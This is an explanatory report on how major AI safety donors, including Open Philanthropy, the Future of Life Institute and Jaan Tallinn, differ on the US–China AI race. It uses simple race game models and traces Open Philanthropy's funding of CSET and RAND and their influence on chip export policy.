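# National-security framing and US–China competition among AI safety funders

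## The funders and the disagreement over the US–China race

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of the systems they build. A few wealthy donors fund much of this work outside the AI companies. They broadly agree that the danger is real but disagree about the competition between the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. Some accept the competition as a condition that safety work has to operate under, while others see it as the main thing to stop.

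Donors with similar fears fund very different work. One grant pays for analysts who advise the US government on staying ahead of China, and another pays for meetings where American and Chinese scientists discuss how both countries might slow down.

### The donors and their money

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest of these donors. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the couple had given more than $4 billion across all causes, including AI safety grants going back to 2015. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* gives a newer total of more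 than $5 billion. Other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, makes grants and campaigns. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Its largest donor by far is the cryptocurrency programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift serves partly as an endowment. FLI's *Finances* page shows spending of $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million went to other charities. FLI refuses money from governments, Big Tech and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do.

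Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and one of FLI's five directors, was a founding engineer of Skype. He invested his Skype money in European start-ups and was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind (Fortune, 2020). He later led the first investment round of Anthropic. He told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he had turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because it would conflict with his work at FLI. Anthropic is now a leading AI company, so Tallinn owns part of a competitor in the race he wants to slow. By his own account, his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024 (*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*). He had promised at least $42 million, a figure tied to the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. Much of his giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommenders advise him on grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations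 Announcement* lists $34.3 million for that year's round.

Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google, where he was chief executive. He and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences, which pays for research, and he separately set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy institute in Washington.

### Four positions

The most hawkish position is that the United States and its allies must keep a lead over China, and that safety work has to fit within that aim. Schmidt is the donor closest to this position. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and whose 2021 final report urged the United States to stay ahead of China.

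Other people reluctantly accept the competition and try to make it less dangerous. They want safety testing, better security at AI companies, and perhaps talks with Beijing on a few shared risks, while keeping the United States ahead. Coefficient Giving roughly fits this group. It said in 2025 that it favored democracies keeping their lead, although its grants have supported more than one approach. The "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is harder to place because it is a plan for winning, but he also takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would first gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries, and would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they give up competing.

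Tallinn would put cooperation first. He told Manifold that slowing down requires international coordination and that, since Chinese officials say they are open to it, nobody should assume an agreement with China is impossible. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), security scholars also debate whether the rapid, competitive race is itself the greatest source of risk.

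The last position is a binding halt to AI development beyond some level of ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, wants an international treaty, and its head, Malo Bourgon, was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). FLI has gradually moved toward this position. In its 2023 open letter, it asked for only a six-month pause, and Tallinn says the letter's drafters included a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause would work without governments. In its 2025 statement, FLI went further and opposed any rush to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before scientists and the public broadly support it.

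These positions overlap, and a funder's vocabulary doesn't reliably show which one it holds. When a US commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI in 2024, FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, objected in the language of national security. Tegmark (2024) wrote that the country should build controllable "tool AI" for specific jobs and so "reinforce U.S leadership for generations to come," a statement a hawk could also have made. A donor's position also doesn't determine whom the donor can fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends Tallinn's money, can recommend grants to charities in any country except "nations considered adversarial to the US."

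### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described the choice behind these positions as one between two "frames" in a 2021 essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?* People in the "competition" frame care most about who gets transformative AI first, because that country or company may end up making decisions for everyone else. They want a less authoritarian country to lead, so they favor investing in its AI industry and often favor an adversarial foreign policy. People in the "caution" frame care most about how the technology arrives. They fear haste, so they favor slowing the flow of money into research, building trust between the major powers and resisting hawkish policy.

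The caution frame rests on Karnofsky's ranking of four outcomes. The worst is misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue their own goals and push humanity aside. A world where rival coalitions already have very advanced technology and scramble to outgrow or attack each other is slightly better. A negotiated settlement is better still, and the best outcome is a long pause in which humanity decides what it wants before doing anything irreversible. If that ranking is right, a race between countries makes the two worst outcomes more likely, whoever wins.

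Karnofsky put "serious weight on both frames," but he expected people to overrate competition. He argued that helping the good guys beat the bad guys is a more stirring cause than avoiding an unintended disaster, and that people are too sure they know who the good guys are. He added that speeding up a favored country's AI industry is lucrative and exciting, whereas misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. He offered no data, but the worry is plausible for a grantmaker because institutions competing for influence in Washington have a strong incentive to choose the story that officials already find easy to believe.

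The frames don't correspond exactly to policies, as he pointed out. A cautious person might want one country to hurry so that it gains a large enough lead to slow down later and work on safety. According to Tallinn, Demis Hassabis once planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safe. The plan failed when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared, because people and ideas move between companies so easily that none of them stays far ahead. A country might hold a lead for longer than a company can. Anyone who favors competition for the sake of caution is betting that it will, and that its leaders will then stop.

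Karnofsky thought the answer depended mainly on the difficulty of alignment, which means building powerful AI that does what people intend. If alignment is very hard, a race is close to suicidal, but if it is easy, the first country to build the technology will probably control it, so it matters most which country gets there first. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents saw less than a 5% chance that alignment failures would drastically worsen the future, and others saw more than 95%. The survey was early and unscientific, but such wide disagreement among specialists helps explain how well-informed donors can end up on opposite sides.

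Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. His wife co-founded the company and is its president, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes that her stake makes it impossible for others to see him as independent.

### Two states that race or hold back

A simple example shows how a state's incentive to race depends on the risk of catastrophe. Two states each choose to race or hold back. Powerful AI is worth 100 to a state that gets it alone and 50 to each if they share it, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If both hold back, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, so each expects 95% of 50, or 47.5. If either races, that chance rises to *c*. A state that races alone expects 100(1−*c*), and its rival gets 0. If both race, each expects 50(1−*c*).

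| | *c* = 20% | *c* = 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back: each expects | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| One races: the racer expects | 80 | 30 |
| One races: the rival expects | 0 | 0 |
| Both race: each expects | 40 | 15 |

If a state's rival races, holding back gets the state nothing, so it does better to race unless catastrophe is certain. If the rival holds back, racing brings 100(1−*c*) and restraint brings 47.5, so racing is better as long as *c* is below 52.5%. Below that level, each state therefore does best to race whatever the other does. Yet once *c* is above 5%, two racers each end up with less than the 47.5 they would get if both held back. Between 5% and 52.5%, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is not enough to resolve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise, so an agreement needs penalties and a way to detect cheating.

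Above 52.5%, a state that expects its rival to hold back now prefers to hold back too, because a lone racer would probably destroy the prize. A state that expects its rival to race still races. This is an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

The more dangerous a state thinks the race is, the less it needs to trust its rival in order to hold back. At *c* = 60%, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 73% likely to do the same. The required confidence falls to 46% at *c* = 70% and to about 12% at *c* = 90%.

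Much of the dispute among donors is about *c*. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay against the entente strategy, Tegmark called the contest a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. In the terms of the example, he thinks *c* is close to 100%. The definition of *AI Racing* on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety debate, implies a lower value. Under that definition, each actor has an incentive to push ahead even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which holds only in the middle range of *c*. Someone who believes Tegmark should conclude that racing is a mistake even for a selfish state, provided that its rival can be brought to hold back too.

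People also disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be. In the example, it scores 0, the same as catastrophe. Someone who expects China to use AI to make a dictatorship permanent might score it at −50, and at *c* = 70% the trust needed for restraint rises from 46% to 63%. Someone who thinks life under a Chinese lead would be tolerable might score it at 30, and the figure drops to about 26%. The 52.5% line is the same in both cases because it applies to a rival that isn't racing. So a hawk and a dove can agree on the odds of disaster but disagree about whether to risk trusting Beijing. Karnofsky took the danger of an entrenched totalitarian regime seriously, but he wrote that there was no government he felt great about.

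Tallinn told Manifold that the Chinese government says reasonable, adult things about AI, but that he finds it very hard to know what lies behind them. This uncertainty can sustain a race even when leaders are alarmed. Suppose American leaders think *c* is 70% but believe that their Chinese counterparts think it is 30%. They should then expect China to race, and their own best reply is to race as well. RAND, the US policy research organization, reached a similar result with its own model, in which incentives keep favoring acceleration until the two sides can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows that the other knows. Donors therefore have a reason to pay for dialogue and verification even if neither changes anyone's estimate of the danger.

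The two thresholds depend on the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a broadly similar game in which players develop AI safely or unsafely. If each player sticks to one way of playing, only mutual unsafe play is stable below a disaster risk of about 51.5% (the closeness to 52.5% is a coincidence). Mutual safe play and mutual unsafe play are both stable between 51.5% and 92.1%. Above 92.1%, only mutual safe play is stable, because a safe player keeps a small payoff even when its rival is reckless. In the two-state example, a safe player with a reckless rival gets nothing, so mutual racing remains stable until disaster is almost certain.

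### The published race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out a fuller version in *Racing to the precipice* (2013), years before governments took much interest. In their model, any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, because its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. The chance of catastrophe therefore results from the teams' choices, whereas the two-state example takes it as given.

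The model also represents hostility as a number called "enmity", which runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster. The two-state example assumes an enmity of 1, since the loser scores 0.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by an amount that depends on µ, but it also raises the chance that the team's victory ends in disaster. With full enmity and µ equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers their chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

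This seems to support the cooperation-first donors, and Armstrong and colleagues did recommend building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Their result about information fits that position less well. If the same two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. On this model, a donor who pays for public reports on how near China is to catching up might be increasing the risk. But the model covers only information about capability. It includes no agreements, so it doesn't address inspections that reveal whether a state is keeping one. Armstrong and colleagues also conceded that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

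### What the example leaves out

States can repeatedly speed up, stop and watch each other, which allows strategies that a single decision rules out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a standstill to a full race, while safety research advances in the background. One possible outcome is "pacing," where the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe and then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both pacing and all-out racing are equilibria. Faster safety progress favors pacing, which is encouraging for donors who fund technical research, but the racing equilibrium remains even when safety progress nearly matches the top speed of development. Avoiding a race therefore depends partly on what each side expects the other to do, as in the assurance game.

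The prize of 100 also leaves out what a country would do after it won, a question the essayist Gwern raises in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. If the United States reached AGI a year or two before China, China would know that it could be done and would race to follow. Washington could sabotage Chinese projects, share the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth and lose its advantage anyway, and Gwern doubts that advocates of racing have settled on any of these. A temporary lead is worth less than a permanent one, and if racing alone brought 70 instead of 100, restraint would become the better reply to restraint at *c* = 32% instead of 52.5%. Advocates of racing therefore need to explain what the lead is for, as the entente strategy does, whatever its other faults.

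Tallinn counts four players in the race, which are the AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and the rest of the world. He leaves out Chinese companies because he thinks their government can restrain them. He thinks the American companies have had little freedom to slow down, since a company that does so alone drops out of the race without ending it. However, he called Anthropic's decision in 2026 to delay the release of its Mythos model the first serious counterexample. He considers the US government the most powerful of the four but deeply conflicted, because almost all of its economic and competitive advantage in AI comes from the American companies.

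## Open Philanthropy's founding of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that advises the US government on AI and other new technologies. It started with a five-year, $55 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, for a total of $101.92 million.

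Open Philanthropy thought American security officials were already too preoccupied with staying ahead, and it hoped experts with the right credentials could get them to worry about accidents and arms races too. Helping the United States win a race was not the stated purpose. CSET did some of the work Open Philanthropy had hoped for, and it also published detailed advice on how to keep China behind in computer chips.

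### Danzig's case against relying on superiority

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, supplied the central idea in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. He accepted the military's reasons for wanting better technology than any adversary but argued that "superiority is not synonymous with security."

Superior weapons make the country safer mainly by deterring deliberate attacks, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. Danzig expected complex, opaque and novel technologies to produce accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects," which appear in a whole system but cannot be found in any one of its parts. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an emergent consequence of how countries had adapted to new technology.

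Rivals make this worse because they soon copy whatever the leader invents, and they may care less about safety or spend less on it. Each advance by the United States therefore tends to put more dangerous systems into more hands. Danzig thought nobody could reliably estimate the resulting risk. He also saw little and declining benefit in the usual reassurance that a human will stay "in the loop."

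He wanted the military to plan for accidents, and to design systems that fail less badly, before it depends on them. His most demanding proposal was that the United States help its opponents control their own technology through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, norms and treaties. A pathogen or AI system that another country releases by accident could do as much damage in America as an American one. Hawks can accept this argument for cooperation because it requires no goodwill toward the other side.

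Open Philanthropy had paid for the report. In August 2017 it gave CNAS $260,000 so that Danzig could finish a manuscript he had already drafted, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Its main stated reason was that it broadly agreed with his concerns. It later renewed the support with $400,352, partly to spread the ideas to security leaders abroad. Open Philanthropy's citation of Danzig in support of CSET therefore adds no independent evidence for his thesis, but the earlier funding shows that it did not invent its worry about superiority to justify the Georgetown grant.

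### The argument for the grant

Luke Muehlhauser investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy. The public explanation, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, starts from the expectation that AI will benefit society overall but bring serious risks. As the technology advances, governments will want to act more often, for example by funding research or regulating. Whether those actions help depends on details that were difficult to foresee in 2019. A funder therefore can't choose the right policies in advance, but it can try to make sure that policymakers get good advice.

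Open Philanthropy agreed with Danzig that officials in national security and foreign policy were "often overly focused on technological superiority." It thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and emergent effects such as arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. It believed a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make all of these risks much worse. Officials who took this concern seriously might act differently, and Open Philanthropy thought CSET's founders were unusually well placed to advise them.

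This last step is the weakest. It assumes that the experts will influence officials more than officials influence them. A think tank needs access to officials, and it gets that access by helping with questions they already have. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, its research agenda is shaped partly by questions from policymakers and other leaders, and partly by topics its staff propose. If policymakers are as fixated on superiority as Open Philanthropy believed, many of their questions will be about superiority.

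Open Philanthropy published four reservations:

- People understood advanced AI so poorly that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice.
- By drawing attention to AI as a security matter, CSET might bring on premature regulation and so do harm.
- The case depended heavily on the founding director, Jason Matheny. If he left, Open Philanthropy "would need to reconsider" its support for CSET's plans.
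- Any new organization would run into serious problems that nobody had anticipated.

Surprisingly, Open Philanthropy listed too much regulation as a concern but not the possibility that CSET would reinforce the focus on superiority it wanted to correct. It still called the grant "an excellent bet" by the standards of "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.

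### Sign uncertainty

Open Philanthropy had a more general reason for funding advice before policies. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser wrote that it was hard to find "intermediate goals" that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Funders often don't know whether they can achieve a goal. In AI governance, they also didn't know whether achieving it would do good or harm, a problem he called "sign uncertainty."

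One of his examples was tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. Speeding up AI development was just as hard to judge. It might make politics less zero-sum by increasing economic growth, but it would also leave less time to prepare.

Muehlhauser imagined a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the 40% is instead split into a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected benefit drops to 10 units, at $100,000 each. If good and harmful effects are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero, no matter how skilled the grantees are.

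The problem is severe for anything that affects the race with China. A wider American lead could give US companies more time to be careful, but it could also convince Beijing that it has to hurry. A funder who can't tell which is more likely has little reason to campaign for or against a wider lead.

Muehlhauser's answer was to mostly fund work that might be useful whichever policies turned out to be right. He favored research into which goals were worth pursuing, support for talented people entering the field, and better training and advice for governments. CSET belonged to the last group, and he gave "great power technology competition" as an example of a subject on which governments needed advice. Open Philanthropy also supported some advocacy, such as calls for better ways to be confident that advanced AI systems will work as intended, but it had no concrete list of policy goals because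 its expectations were still changing.

Muehlhauser opened the essay with a success story. As the Soviet Union broke apart in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger that its nuclear weapons would fall into the wrong hands. Carnegie's president arranged for the task force's experts, who included the future defense secretary Ash Carter, to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then introduced a law, which Carter helped draft, to help the former Soviet states decommission their weapons. By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the story only to show that policy can greatly reduce the risk from a technology, but it resembles the plan for CSET, in which foundations pay for expertise and the experts get to advise people in power. The difference is that loose warheads, the problem Nunn and Lugar needed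 help with, were clearly bad.

Paying for advice still leaves it uncertain whether the effect will be good or harmful, because the people who receive the advice choose the policy. A well-informed government determined to race may race more effectively. In the Oxford model described earlier, hostile teams take greater risks once they know how capable their rivals are. Better information helps if officials already have sensible aims or if the information changes their aims. Since Open Philanthropy thought officials' aims were skewed, its plan depended on changing them.

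### The founding staff and Matheny's departure

From 2015 to 2018, Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. He had also worked for years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on meat grown from cells. Open Philanthropy thought that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and that nobody else combined this outlook with such strong security credentials. It had checked his reputation in private conversations with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking.

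Most of the senior people he recruited came from the same world:

- William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's center for open-source intelligence.
- Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security.
- Michael Sulmeyer had directed planning for cyber policy at the Pentagon.
- Jamie Baker had served on the National Security Council staff and been chief judge of the military's highest court.
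- Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown and had written a book on cybersecurity and relations between states.

Helen Toner had the closest ties to the funder, having worked as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she investigated the first grant for Danzig. She then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI before joining CSET as director of strategy. Open Philanthropy's published biographies of the founding team mentioned no technical research on AI safety. The team's strength was its standing with security officials. Open Philanthropy expected "safety-conscious" advice from all of them, but it singled out Matheny as unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, which helps explain why it put so much emphasis on his staying.

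He stayed for a little over two years. On March 8, 2021, CSET announced that he was joining the Biden administration. He held three titles there, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021): deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, National Security Council coordinator for technology and national security, and deputy director for national security at the White House science office. He left the White House in June 2022 and went on to run RAND.

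Five months after Matheny left CSET, Open Philanthropy recommended the $38.92 million, to be paid over three years. It explained in two paragraphs that the money would add to its original support, particularly for work on security and AI. It didn't mention Matheny or say whether it had reconsidered anything. It may have reconsidered privately, and it was somewhat reassuring that his successor, Murdick, came from the founding team. Still, the public condition seems to have had little effect on the funding.

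On a more charitable reading, the event that was supposed to make Open Philanthropy think again was also the kind of success it had hoped for. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare people for key roles in policy, and its director had just taken one of the top technology jobs in the White House.

Murdick told the student newspaper The Hoya, in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, that the first funding was "basically a risk" and the new grant a "validation." CSET put the increase at $42 million, about $3 million more than Open Philanthropy's figure. When it received the grant, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports.

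### Research on chips, China and talent

CSET planned to spend its first two years on AI. Matheny told the trade press that demand for AI policy analysis had grown much faster than supply (Friedman, *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center*). The center's early topics were scientific and industrial competitiveness, the movement of talent and knowledge, and the ways AI interacts with other technologies.

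CSET's chip research became especially influential. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, as the step in chipmaking where China depended most on other countries. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the machines China needed to make advanced chips, so the governments involved could preserve their advantage by coordinating their export controls. CSET predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within a decade.

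Other CSET papers considered which restrictions to impose. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* proposed controlling chipmaking equipment before chips, because a ban on chips alone would push China to build its own factories. It found new controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and most datasets unnecessary. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* was blunter, and recommended that the United States and its allies "undercut China's efforts" and keep the country dependent on imports of advanced chips. This research later informed the US controls on chip exports.

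CSET also studied China directly, often from Chinese-language documents. Hannas's team tracked how China acquires foreign technology and later published several reports arguing that Chinese researchers were pursuing AGI by a wider range of methods than American companies were. Another team examined nearly 3,000 contracts for AI-related military goods and services to see how Chinese companies work with the People's Liberation Army. According to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the results informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports.

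CSET's work on talent focuses less on rivals. It has studied immigration, training and the supply of AI and cybersecurity workers, and in 2025 it released PATHWISE, a tool that shows where the United States produces these workers and where employers want them. CSET still presents talent as a matter of American competitiveness and security.

### From CSET into government

Open Philanthropy wanted CSET to train people for important policy jobs, and CSET succeeded. When Open Philanthropy announced the 2021 grant, former CSET staff were already working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress.

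Saif Khan, who wrote the early chip briefs, became a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. He was later the commerce secretary's main adviser on AI policy, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The Commerce Department administers the export controls he had written about. Buchanan spent all four years of the Biden presidency in the White House and rose to special adviser for AI, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. Tarun Chhabra, a co-author of a 2020 CSET report on working with allies, later held Matheny's former title of coordinator. He has since joined Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*.

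Matheny brought Buchanan into government through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks, according to government records obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for his government work under this arrangement.

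Critics objected anyway. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip restrictions. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained that borrowed AI experts might be shaping policy to benefit their organizations' funders. But the Examiner acknowledged that a tie to CSET doesn't prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

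Buchanan answered that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and reported only to Biden and senior White House staff. He said he had spent his whole career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He put both aims in one sentence and evidently saw no conflict between them, although Danzig had argued that trying to stay ahead of China makes it harder to make AI safe.

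### Money and leadership since 2021

For its first several years, CSET depended overwhelmingly on Open Philanthropy, the only donor in the top tier ($10 million or more) of CSET's list of cumulative gifts. The next tier, from $1 million to just under $10 million, includes Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation.

The 2021 money was due to last until 2025, so CSET needed other donors. In CSET's *2023 Annual Report*, Murdick promised to diversify its funding in the coming year. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page lists one grant from this period, $275,000 in October 2024 for 12 months of general support. Open Philanthropy's three grants had averaged more than $14 million a year from 2019 to 2025, so it would take over 50 grants the size of Hewlett's to replace one year of that support.

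In 2025, Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls, each gave CSET at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt and Hewlett were among those who gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Apple, the defense contractor Leidos, and Nvidia, whose chips are the subject of the export controls, gave smaller sums. Danzig also gave. Open Philanthropy isn't on the year's donor list, but the relationship may not have ended, because the list covers new gifts and CSET had expected the earlier grant to fund it through 2025. Still, the absence suggests that CSET's budget depends less on its founding donor than it once did.

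Toner succeeded Murdick in September 2025, at first as interim executive director, and CSET's *Our Team* now lists her as executive director. She leads about 50 people, so CSET is roughly the size it was in 2021. In October 2025 the center created an advisory board whose members include Alan Estevez, who formerly ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in charge of export controls.

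### How far the work matched the aim

Some of CSET's work is close to what Danzig had asked for. In a 2019 brief for CSET, Imbrie and Kania evaluated safety and security measures that rival powers might adopt for their mutual benefit. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* suggested raising AI safety in the existing US–China and US–Russia talks on cyber security, nuclear issues and strategic stability. Militaries tend to judge each other by worst-case possibilities, and discussing how each side tests its systems could make those possibilities seem less alarming. CSET also had a multimillion-dollar grant program for technical research, which Toner ran before she became director.

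In the summer of 2025, CSET held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. If AI systems take over improving AI, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. CSET chose the subject because AI insiders talked about it constantly while policymakers hardly discussed it. Bringing it to Washington is a good example of what Open Philanthropy had in mind, since officials interested only in the lead over China would have had little reason to ask about it.

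CSET's work on competition is at least as prominent. Khan testified at a Senate hearing on strategic competition with China. CSET's first spring symposium, in 2025, was titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, with Estevez as the main speaker. Toner's priorities for 2026 begin with closer analysis of the American and Chinese technology industries and the responsible use of AI in US national security. They also include more work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI, but CSET's governance team plans to examine how good governance can make democracies more competitive. An official could read much of this work without encountering the idea that technological superiority might make the country less safe.

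Not every CSET paper on China departed from the grant, however. Open Philanthropy objected to a single-minded pursuit of superiority, not to any interest in it, and one of CSET's original goals was to assess technology in countries that concerned US policymakers. Chip controls might even be defended in Danzig's terms, since slowing the spread of dangerous technology to states that handle it carelessly could prevent accidents. CSET's *AI Chips* promised further research on how to use the allies' advantage to ensure "beneficial development and adoption" of AI, which treats the lead as a means to that goal. But Danzig thought that rivals almost always catch up soon, and he wanted their cooperation on safety. Undercutting China's chip industry may make that cooperation harder to get.

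Which of the two kinds of work changed policy matters more than the balance between them. The best-documented influence of CSET's people is on export controls, and Semafor called Buchanan one of the controls' "key architects." The proposals for talks with rivals have no comparable record of influence. We would expect this if officials took the advice from CSET that fitted what they already wanted, and it counts against the hope that experts inside government would correct officials' priorities.

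In 2020, Muehlhauser included chip research in a list of work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome. He listed one of Khan's analyses of chip supply chains alongside *Technology Roulette* and Imbrie and Kania's brief on cooperation. He presumed that each had helped only slightly, and he was typically still unsure whether it had helped at all or done harm.

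## Open Philanthropy's gifts to the RAND Corporation

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became president of the RAND Corporation in July 2022, and Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND followed. Between April 2023 and May 2025 it made six gifts for work on AI and related policy, worth $32 million in total. A seventh, in September 2025, added $10 million. CSET had received more than twice as much, but as a new organization. At RAND, Open Philanthropy was paying an old defense research institution, with its own clients, habits and reputation, to take up AI.

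### Safety money in a contract research organization

RAND was founded in 1948 and is based in Santa Monica, California. It works on national security, health, education and international affairs, according to the Improve the News Foundation's *RAND Corporation*, and the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) on file with Congress calls it nonpartisan. It is funded mainly by contracts under which its researchers answer questions from government agencies.

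RAND already had researchers, a graduate school and access to officials, all of which a new think tank has to develop. But a donor to an established institution can't choose its purpose or most of its staff, and some of those staff may not want it to take up the donor's subject.

Gift money is also unusually valuable to a contract organization because it pays for research that no client has requested. CSET took some of its questions from officials. Researchers with their own funds can study accidents or loss of control even if no agency is interested, though officials still decide which findings to use.

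Matheny's priorities combined the two concerns that divide the funders. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), published as he started the job, lists those priorities, beginning with strengthening the competitiveness of democracies and including preventing technological disaster.

### The gifts

Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, describes the first gift in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Most later gifts have similar entries. The best available record of the September 2025 gift is Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a public database entry that reproduces the funder's announcement.

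| Date | Amount | Use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training program, research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program, graduate school, China studies center, research fund | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program, research fund | Good Ventures |
| July 2024 (probable date) | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
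| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI systems | Longterm Wiki |

The July 2024 date for the $5 million gift is an inference. Open Philanthropy announced the gift without a date but titled it "Emerging Technology Initiatives (2024)", and it mentioned support from July 2024 when describing its August 2024 and May 2025 gifts. The undated gift is almost certainly that July 2024 support, so counting them separately would overstate the total by $5 million.

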